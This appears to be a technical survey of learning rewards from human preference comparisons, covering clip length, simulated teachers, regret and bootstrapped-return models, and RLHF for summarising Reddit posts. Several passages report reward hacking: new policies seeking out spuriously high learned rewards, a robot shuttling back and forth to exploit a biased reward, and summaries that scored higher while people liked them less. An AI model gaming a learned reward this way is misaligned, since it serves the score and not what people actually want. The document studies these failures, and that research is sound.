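**True scores instead of comparisons.** In this test, the program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the computer fitted the reward model to those totals. A total contains more information than a choice, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to fit. On Atari, where the experimenters had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, results varied by game and neither method was better overall. The program's scores contained no human error, so the test doesn't show that people are bad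 at giving scores. Christiano and colleagues say that people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons, but they base this on their experience of collecting labels.

Comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results on the robot tasks for the same number of comparisons. This test was not run on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames in a row.

### How long a clip should be

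A longer clip taught the reward model more than a shorter one, but less per frame. Shorter clips therefore made better use of the footage, but making clips very short saved hardly any judging time, because people still took a while to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest length at which this was true, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

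This rule depends on how fast people watch, so it doesn't account for cases where a longer clip would change their minds. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested clips of 1 to 20 steps with synthetic labels. The benefit of longer clips ranged from large to none across experiments.

A more recent analysis gives a formula for the trade-off. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess at what will follow. The guess may be wrong by up to ν. If people watch N steps of footage in all, cut into clips of L steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below

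1/(1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where γ is the discount, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first part grows with clip length, because the same footage yields fewer clips to average over. The second part shrinks, because the guess concerns a more distant future. With γ at 0.99, for example, a 5-step clip leaves 96% of the guessing error in place and a 40-step clip leaves 68%.

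The formula implies that the best length increases with the labelling budget, because a large N makes the first part small enough to allow longer clips. Assmus and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with six budgets and lengths from 5 to 40 steps. The best lengths did increase with the budget. However, their labels were synthetic, and they measured labelling effort by the number of steps watched. This measure leaves out the time a person needs to work out what is happening in a clip, which was the main reason for avoiding very short clips in 2017.

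### Simulated judges and real ones

Human labels are slow to collect, so many experiments use a program as the judge. A program that never makes a mistake makes the test too easy, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated teachers that each have one fault.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
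| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

In a 25-step clip, the myopic teacher gives the first step only 8% as much weight as the last. The mistaken teacher errs more often than Christiano and colleagues had allowed for. They assumed that 10% of answers were random guesses, half of which would be right by chance, so only 5% of answers would be wrong.

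Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One, PrefPPO, is a modernised version of the 2017 system. The other, PEBBLE, adds two steps. Before the first question, it trains the policy to reach as many different states as possible, so that the early clips show something worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the rewards for all past experience so that the policy can keep learning from that experience. PEBBLE did better on most tasks.

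Wrong answers often led to poor performance in both algorithms. Both did fairly well with teachers that skipped questions or declared ties. On Quadruped, a hard walking task, these teachers were even more useful than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which probably pushes their scores too far apart.

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues also found that PEBBLE learned best from the pairs whose outcome the reward model was least sure of, even though more of these pairs ended in ties. This seems to support choosing questions by disagreement, but people may not answer such questions well. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports an experiment in which people agreed with the true reward less often as the clips became closer in reward, and cautions that picking "informative" pairs can make this worse. The questions that would be most useful for training can therefore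 also be the ones that people most often get wrong.

Clips can also be hard to compare because they show different parts of a job. To open a window, a robot arm must first grasp the handle and then pull it, so a person may have to compare a neat grasp with a clumsy pull. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed 20-step clips of an expert policy at this task to people, who tended to prefer the clip from later in the task. The computer can learn from such an answer that pulling comes after grasping, but little about how to do either. They therefore estimate how long the policy takes to get from one state to another, and pair clips that are close by this measure. This improved learning on tasks with several stages and did not harm it on single-stage tasks.

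*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted teachers, which simulate human judges, with human teachers on seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people. Most of the gap came from one walking robot, whose scores fell from 108 to 91 on one dataset and from 66 to 59 on another. The differences on the other five datasets were small.

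However, this measures people against a reward function that a programmer wrote, and people may have good reasons to disagree with it. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true reward printed above each one to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip because the movement in the other looked clumsy or indirect. These choices would count as mistakes in a simulated teacher.

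### Getting more pairs from each answer

Normally a person compares two clips, and the computer then draws two new ones. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method that keeps one of the old clips for the next question. The sequential version compares each new clip with the one just before it, while the root version compares it with the best clip so far.

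The gain comes from inferring some comparisons instead of asking people to make them. If a new clip beats the current favourite, the computer assumes that it would also beat every clip the favourite has beaten. With the clips in random order, 100 answers yield on average about 139 pairs in the sequential version and 192 in the root version, compared with 100 for ordinary comparisons.

In simulation with synthetic labels, the root version raised the average success rate on six robot-arm tasks from 66% to 82%, a relative gain of 25%. On five walking and running tasks, it raised the average reward by 29%, but nearly two thirds of that gain came from Quadruped, where results varied widely between runs. The sequential version gained 10% on the walking and running tasks and almost nothing on the arm tasks.

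Hwang and colleagues also tried the method with 35 people. Five of them trained a policy from scratch with 200 answers each, and the root version beat ordinary comparisons by 48%. Participants rated the root version 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction and ordinary comparisons 2.2. They said comparing each new clip with their favourite was convenient. On a real robot arm that had to put a block in a given place, success rose from 34% to 51% with the same 800 answers.

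All the extra pairs depend on the assumption that a person who prefers clip A to clip B, and B to clip C, also prefers A to C. If a person mistakenly picks a poor clip over the favourite, the computer also labels the poor clip as better than every clip the favourite had beaten, so one mistake produces many wrong labels. The improvement with real people suggests that this risk was worth taking on these tasks, but it may not be on tasks where the assumption fails.

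### Judging clips, rewarding steps

The person judges a whole clip, but the policy normally learns from a reward for each step. Suppose the answers imply that a five-step clip is worth 5 points. The reward model could give each step 1 point, give the first step all 5, or give the first step 10 and the last −5. Each option adds up to 5, so they all predict the same choices. Judgements of other clips with similar steps rule out some of these possibilities, but *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that they don't rule out enough. According to the paper, a reward model trained on whole clips ranks them well but is unreliable on single steps, because people never judged those steps individually.

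PAWS therefore uses the learned function only on clips. It starts from recorded behaviour and a set of comparisons. From these it learns the *advantage* of each action, roughly how much better or worse the action is in the long run than what the best policy would do on average from that state. It adds these up over a clip, fits the totals to the comparisons with Bradley-Terry, and then trains the policy to imitate the recorded clips, with more weight on the better ones:

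weight of a clip = e^(total advantage / λ)

With λ at 1, a clip whose total is 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one whose total is 0. A larger λ makes the weights more even. Every action in a clip gets the same weight, so how the total is split between steps no longer matters.

Taranovic and colleagues learned advantages from 500 comparisons on ten robot-arm tasks, then used them to weight either whole clips or individual steps. Weighting whole clips gave a success rate of 78%. Weighting each step by its own advantage gave 67% with a simple network and 63% with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were 51% and 52% for clips, and 40% and 44% for steps.

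Two further tests varied the length of the clips. In the first, when the policy learned from single steps, its performance fell sharply as the judged clips grew from 1 step to about 16, and then stayed low. Performance was much steadier when the policy learned from whole clips. In the second test, the advantages were trained on 64-step clips, but the clips were cut into shorter pieces before the policy was updated. The success rate was 78% with the full 64 steps, 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

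These results are good evidence that per-step rewards learned from clips are less reliable than they look. It is less certain that PAWS is the right solution. The best rival method reached 74% with 500 comparisons, and with 50 it did about as well as PAWS. The recordings also came from four policies of different skill, so each clip tended to be good or bad throughout. If a robot crosses a room well but hits something halfway, PAWS gives the collision the same weight as the rest of the crossing. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that weighting single steps would work better if good and bad actions were mixed at random.

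In a small test, ten people each made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. On opening a door, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and the best competing method 77%. On pressing a button, the figures were 57% and 55%, too close to show which method was better.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

If a reward model has captured what people want, it should be able to train a new policy from scratch. Researchers usually report only the performance of the first policy, which was trained alongside the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model, trained a new policy on it, and measured that policy's performance by the true reward.

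On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of questions while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the first policy better and the second policy worse. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the clips in the dataset showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longer run had learned a lot about good running but little about the stages leading up to it, so it couldn't identify improvements in the bad running that a new policy starts with.

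They found another cause in a toy world with two rooms, where the policy earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room. A single network sometimes gave places there a very high reward for no reason, and some new policies sought out those places and earned almost no real reward. Averaging five networks made these false rewards smaller, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. The first policy did about equally well with one network or five, so the usual test would have missed the problem.

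The experiments used synthetic labels and very simple tasks, and the effect of extra practice did not clearly appear in the toy world. McKinney and colleagues don't claim that their remedies would work on larger systems. Their main point is that anyone who wants to reuse a reward model with a better algorithm or a different robot has to test it on a new policy, because the first policy's success proves little about the reward model. A developer who only needs the first policy can keep it and discard the reward model.

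### Practice in 2026

The basic method has changed very little since 2017. *PrefO2O* (2026) and *UBP2* (2026) both still use pairs of clips, summed rewards and the Bradley-Terry model. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scores each state-action pair separately as the most common reward model in the field, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls the same design standard. The robotics paper also still tests with a scripted judge, whose B-Pref-style errors change 16% or 28% of the labels.

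One alternative is a transformer that processes a whole stretch of behaviour before assigning rewards. A burst of speed may look good on its own but bad just before a fall, and a model that processes one step at a time can miss the connection. Yuan and colleagues use several such reward models and combine them differently for each clip, because annotators apply different standards and sometimes contradict their earlier answers.

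The source of the labels has changed more. Many researchers now train on fixed collections of comparisons from crowds of annotators, so nobody judges the new policy's behaviour while it trains. This makes algorithms easy to compare, but it removes the repeated requests for human judgement that prevented the endless rallies in Pong. To reduce this problem, many of these methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Other researchers replace the annotators with AI. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that handles both images and text compares scenes of a simulated robot arm, in pairs or larger groups.

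A few methods leave out part of the usual procedure. Assmus and colleagues train the policy directly on choices between clips, with no reward model, but this needs new answers throughout training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function a person has written and use comparisons to correct its mistakes. They compare whole trajectories because they worry that the usual formula misdescribes how people judge clips.

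## Comparing actions and states, and judging long-run prospects

The usual formula scores a clip by the rewards inside it, but a person watching a robot head for a wall will probably think ahead to the crash. How far ahead people look changes what their answers mean. The problem is clearest when they judge a single action or state, because they then have little to judge except what they expect to happen later.

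### Actions and states

A person who says that the robot should turn left at the sofa may mean that turning left is better at that moment, or that it leads to a better crossing. Wirth and colleagues therefore distinguish short-term from long-term preferences. Only long-term answers already describe the best policy. If the left turn is smooth but leads to a dead end, the computer can't learn from comparisons within single states how to weigh the smooth turn against the dead end.

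State preferences have the same ambiguity. Someone who prefers the spot by the bookcase to the spot behind the sofa may like the spot itself or what the robot can do from there. If they like the spot itself, their preference doesn't determine whether one visit to an excellent spot is worth more than several visits to a good one. If they like what the robot can do from there, the robot only has to move to the best state within reach, provided it knows where its actions lead.

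Wirth and colleagues show that action and state preferences can both be rewritten as trajectory preferences. "Left is better than right at the sofa" becomes a preference for the one-step trajectory (sofa, left) over (sofa, right). A preference for the bookcase over the sofa becomes a set of preferences for taking the best action at the bookcase over each possible action at the sofa. This puts all the data in one format but doesn't show how far ahead the person was looking. The rewritten state preference also depends on the best action at the bookcase, which the computer hasn't yet learned.

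Chess annotators judge moves and positions separately, as Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They can give a move one of six marks, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, to rate it against the other moves available. They use a different set of symbols to describe the players' prospects in a position, showing who is ahead and roughly by how much. An excellent move may be the only escape from immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, and a bad move may miss a checkmate but leave the player comfortably ahead.

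### Showing the judge what happens next

Foreseeing the best continuation of every action is hard for a person, so Fürnkranz and colleagues use a method called preference-based approximate policy iteration, which produces continuations for the judge to compare.

1. The computer puts a simulated robot in each of a set of sample states.
2. In each state, it tries every action and then lets the current policy finish the run. It repeats this several times, because results vary. Each of these runs is a *roll-out*.
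3. The judge compares the roll-outs that began with one action to those that began with another. A clear winner gives an action preference for that state.
4. The computer trains a model to rank the actions in any state. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the process starts again.

The judge no longer has to imagine the future, but the answers now depend on the current policy. If the robot squeezes between the sofa and the wall and then gets stuck under the current policy, squeezing through will look like a mistake. It might be the quickest route under a better policy, so the judge has to repeat the comparisons as the policy improves.

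In the experiments, a program judged the actions. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart and to rock a car back and forth until it got out of a steep valley. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared their method with an older one that learned from a state only when one action clearly beat all the others. With nine possible actions, the older method could use 27% of the sample states in the pole task and 15% in the car task. The new method could use 78% and 54%, because it could also learn from a clear result between two mediocre actions. As the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, the older method's best success rate fell, while the new method's hardly changed.

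Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried the method on a simulation of chemotherapy. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60, but this method didn't require a numerical reward for death. The program ranked a course of treatment that the patient survived above one that the patient didn't. If the patient survived both, it compared toxicity and tumour size separately. Some pairs of treatments could not be ranked.

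The method needs a simulator that can start from any state. Human judges would also need a lot of viewing time, since five actions make ten pairs to compare in every state. Comparing two random actions per state also worked, but it took more simulated steps to reach the same success rate.

### Partial return and regret

People can also judge a clip either by what it shows or by what is likely to follow, since a clip usually ends before the run does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall when the clip ends. In the other, it is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out this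 kind of answer by telling their contractors to judge only what they saw happen.

The paper proposes that people judge clips by *regret* instead. The definition needs two quantities:

V\*(s) = the average return from state s if the robot acts as well as possible

Q\*(s, a) = the same, except that the robot must take action a first

The advantage of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero. The two models of choice are then

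partial return: P(A over B) = sigmoid(partial return of A − partial return of B)

regret: P(A over B) = sigmoid(regret of B − regret of A)

When every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves

regret = V\*(first state) − partial return − V\*(last state)

Suppose that each move has a reward of −1 and that the robot starts five moves from its goal, so V\* is −5. A clip of two moves towards the goal ends three moves away, where V\* is −3, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. A clip of two moves away from the goal ends seven moves away, where V\* is −7, so its regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

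Regret also doesn't depend on luck. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. This helps with the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, where choices based on partial return hardly distinguished a prize of 8 from a prize of 12. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 12, even if the gamble loses in the clip, and the safe action when the prize is 8, even if the gamble wins.

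*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves a general version of this result. If people judge by regret and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length an unlimited number of times, then any reward function that fits their choices as well as possible has the same best policies as the true one. This is because the clips with zero regret rank highest, and these clips show the best actions. The result holds even if people never make mistakes.

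Choices based on partial return come with no such guarantee. They have the problems with gambles and with constants added to the reward, and they also can't show how much people care about the future when each clip is only one step long. Adding a constant affects regret because it can change which behaviour is best. If each move earned 1 instead of losing 1, the robot's best behaviour would be to avoid the goal forever, and people who judged by regret would answer differently.

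The theorem is about what unlimited data could reveal, and it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. That's a strong assumption for a task they couldn't do well themselves.

### How people chose in a delivery game

The same researchers tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. The instructions said that the van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and loses $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

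| Model | Average cross-entropy loss | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The percentages are geometric averages calculated from the losses.) Regret predicts the choices better, though neither model predicts them very well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. This is more direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip.

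The researchers then learned reward functions from the choices. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer choices, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policies did worse than driving at random.

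The game was designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route, which makes the result more convincing. But it is one small game, and the participants knew the exact value of everything in it. The van's moves also had predictable outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether people ignore luck, as they do in the regret model.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

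If people do judge by regret, most developers are using the wrong formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences. The computer fits a number to each step so that the sums predict people's choices. If those choices come from regret, these numbers are advantages, but the developer treats them as rewards and trains a policy on them.

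In the example where each move costs 1, the true reward is −1 in either direction. The advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away from it. A robot trained with these advantages as its reward still heads for the goal, because its highest possible total from any state is 0, and only the best actions achieve that. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as the reward always preserves the best policies. Doing so can also speed up training, since the robot finds out at once whether a move was good. In simulated grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward. The developer could also skip reinforcement learning and have the robot take the action with the highest advantage.

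Problems arise when the learned advantages contain errors, such as an added constant that can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length. If both advantages are 1.5 too high, a move towards the goal earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. The robot then gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so it will keep doing that forever instead of reaching the goal. A negative error makes the robot try to end the run quickly, which is bad for a task that is supposed to continue.

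Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with synthetic choices based on regret. In 1,080 runs, they compared a policy trained on the learned advantages as rewards with one that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which policy would do better by checking whether the loop with the highest total reward had a positive or negative total, and whether the best policy ended the episode.

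The mistake therefore does little harm when the best action in every state scores close to zero. Letting clips continue past the end of a run, with zero reward for every step after it, brought the scores closer to zero but not all the way. A constant error is also harmless if every run lasts equally long. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the partial-return formula has worked so well, but they warn against relying on the formula because it often produces an arbitrary tendency to end or prolong runs.

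Language models are a special case because training favours the highest-scoring answer whether the score is a reward or an advantage, as long as a whole answer counts as one action that ends the episode. Knox and colleagues argue that "advantage" is the more sensible reading for a chatbot, because an advantage already takes later turns of the conversation into account. If the score were a reward, it would be odd to ignore the rewards from those turns.

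### Learning the policy directly

If the choices reveal advantages, a computer can use them to train a policy without a reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its options open. In this version, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

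A\*(s, a) = α × log π\*(a | s)

Here π\* is the best policy, and α sets how much weight the policy puts on variety. Hejna and colleagues substitute this expression into the regret model. A clip's score becomes α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions (with later steps discounted), and training adjusts the policy until these scores predict people's choices.

Suppose that α is 1, there is no discounting, and the current policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the two in clip B 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.25 and 0.10, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or 71%. If the person chooses A, training makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the computer can't add a constant to all of them, and the problem of the shuttling robot doesn't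 arise.

Many policies still fit a small dataset equally well, including some that favour actions not in the data. Hejna and colleagues address this by giving the rejected clip less weight, which moves the policy towards the recorded actions in general.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks with 64-step clips. The main baseline learned a reward function first and then trained a policy on it. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when it had exact information about the robot's state, and about equally well on most tasks when it had only images. Training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline. Its advantage on images was larger when a program labelled every possible pair of clips, but for 2,500 clips that means about 3.1 million comparisons.

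All these labels followed the regret model, so the tests show that the method works when its assumption is true. The results with 100 or 500 real human choices per dataset were mixed. Contrastive preference learning beat its rival 109 to 89 on one dataset for the Hopper robot but lost 48 to 72 on one for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot choices don't follow regret, because a single person made them according to a rule planned in advance. The method also requires knowing how heavily people discount the future, which would be hard to find out in practice.

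Direct preference optimisation, which trains language models without a reward model, is a special case in which both clips are one step long and start in the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a variant that replaces the log-probability with the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability to a reference policy's.

### Separating goals from beliefs

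The regret model assumes that people know how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* describes a robot that must go right to reach treasure on a grid with solid edges. One person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, and therefore prefers a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that assumes the person knows the edges are solid will infer that the person wants something on the left.

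The paper's alternative is the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(last state)

V is the future reward that the person expects, whether or not they are right. Assmus and colleagues use much the same idea in their analysis of clip length. The computer fits the reward and V to the choices together, then keeps the reward and discards V. In the treasure example, V represents the mistaken belief as a high value for the left edge. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because they expect this to help win the game. V can account for that expectation, so the reward concerns only winning.

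The next table shows whether unlimited choices would lead to a reward function that matches the person's goals, according to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. The results for choices based on regret apply to a computer that knows how the environment works.

| How the person chooses | Computer assumes partial return | Computer assumes regret | Computer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
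| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return assumption is never worse than the alternatives in this table. It works for choices based on partial return because the computer can set V to zero everywhere. But the computer also has more to learn under this assumption, which the table doesn't take into account. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, and one of them wrongly believed that it could pass through walls. The computer recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, but it took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's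 range. That is more than eight times as many as the delivery experiment collected, for a much smaller grid. The paper doesn't test the model on real people.

### Clips that start in different places

The three models give different answers when one clip starts close to the goal and the other far away. Suppose again that each move has a reward of -1.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
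|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 5 moves from the goal and goes 2 moves further away | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Starts 20 moves from the goal and goes 2 moves closer | −2 | 0 | −20 |

Under partial return, people would be equally likely to choose either clip. Under regret, 98% would choose the second, because the robot in it made better decisions. Under bootstrapped return, nearly everyone would choose the first, because that robot is still closer to the goal. Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether a person is judging the robot's driving or its situation.

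The delivery experiment suggests that people take the starting position into account. But in Luan and colleagues' window-opening test, people tended to prefer the later of two clips of an expert policy. An expert makes few bad decisions at any stage, so if people judged by regret, they would split almost evenly. Bootstrapped return easily explains the preference, since the later clip ends nearer to success. Partial return can also explain it if the reward rises as the window opens. How people treat starting positions may well vary with the task and the question.

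One solution is to compare only clips that start in the same state. The value of the starting state then cancels out, and regret and bootstrapped return make the same predictions, provided that actions have predictable results and the person correctly judges what the best policy would achieve. Another is to compare clips that end in the same state. Under bootstrapped return, the person's beliefs about the future then don't affect the comparison. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* found in simulations that this sped up learning, especially when differences in V were large. If the clips share both states, all three models make the same predictions in a predictable environment, so the developer doesn't have to know which one people follow. Answers to the same prompt already share a starting state. For robots, a simulator can return to an earlier state, but recordings of a real robot may contain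 few matching pairs.

### Asking people to judge in a particular way

A developer can try to get people to answer as a formula predicts, instead of finding a formula that fits how they already answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game and pairs of clips that started in the same state. They wanted to change how people turned their goals into answers without changing the goals.

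In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. The third trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a different game with a spaceship. In the last two experiments, only the wording of the question differed between groups, and the control group always saw "Which path do you prefer?" One of these two experiments added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so good decisions could have bad results. The tunnels made it possible to separate regret from the change in expected return, which counts what actually happened, including luck.

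| What the researchers changed | Target | People (target group / control group) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
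| Training on another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

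Showing the numbers had a clear effect, even though nobody told people to use them. This proves only that people can be influenced. It isn't a practical method, because a developer who could calculate the numbers would already have the reward function. Training is more practical, and it worked well within one game, but people who had learned to calculate regret didn't keep doing so in the spaceship game. They reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people in the spaceship game already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

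Training made the learned reward worse in only one case, which also involved partial return. People followed the model more closely, but choices based on partial return can leave the best policy undetermined even when people follow the model perfectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the poor result on this lack of information.

Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to predict. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how closely people followed regret. In the game with tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, but it moved them significantly towards regret. The statistical tests compared individual judgements,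 which came from only nine or ten people in each group, so the smaller effects may not hold for other people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking people more than one kind of question. With a lottery, for example, people could judge the outcomes, which would show that winning is better than losing, and the decision to buy a ticket, which would show that buying one is a mistake. A computer could learn from both kinds of answer if each were labelled with the question it answered.

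## One judgement for a whole answer

People who train language models usually ask annotators to compare two complete answers to the same prompt. A complete answer doesn't break off in the middle of the action as a clip does, but the annotator's single choice covers everything in it. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished answer and outputs one number, which the policy receives as its reward after the last token.

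### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) applied the method to summarisation, where quality is hard to define. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The starting policy had already learned to imitate summaries written by the posters themselves, so it wrote readable text before anyone judged it.

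Contractors first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The reward model learned only which summary they preferred, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

In an earlier project, contractors liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often everyone agreed. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three contractors raised agreement with researchers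 from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one opinion per pair to cover more pairs.

The policy then learned to maximise

reward = r(post, summary) − β × log(π(summary | post) / π_start(summary | post))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_start is the policy before this training. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π_start, and β sets the size of the penalty. When the penalty was too small, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less.

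People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons over the ones the posts' authors wrote 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, they did so 43% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons about 65% of the time, even after correcting for their greater length. The project took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

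These summaries were very short. A chatbot's answer may be ten times as long, and annotators still give it a single verdict.

### One false sentence

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot why there are seasons, and it replies:

1. Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees.
2. In June, the northern half leans towards the sun and has long days.
3. Earth is also closest to the sun in June, which adds to the heat.
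4. In December, the northern half leans away and has short days.

The third sentence of the detailed answer is false, since Earth is closest to the sun in early January. The other answer is vague but contains no errors, and the annotator picks the detailed one. We can't tell from this choice whether they missed the mistake or noticed it and forgave it.

Suppose also that the reward model gives this answer 2 points and a typical answer to the prompt 1.5. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms credit every token with the extra 0.5, so the policy becomes more likely to write the false sentence as well as the true ones. If the answer had scored 1, the policy would have become less likely to write any of these sentences, including the true ones.

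Stiennon and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also trains a *value function* to predict the final reward from the text so far. If the predicted reward fell at the third sentence, PPO could attribute a low score to that sentence. But the value function learns to make these predictions from the same whole-answer scores.

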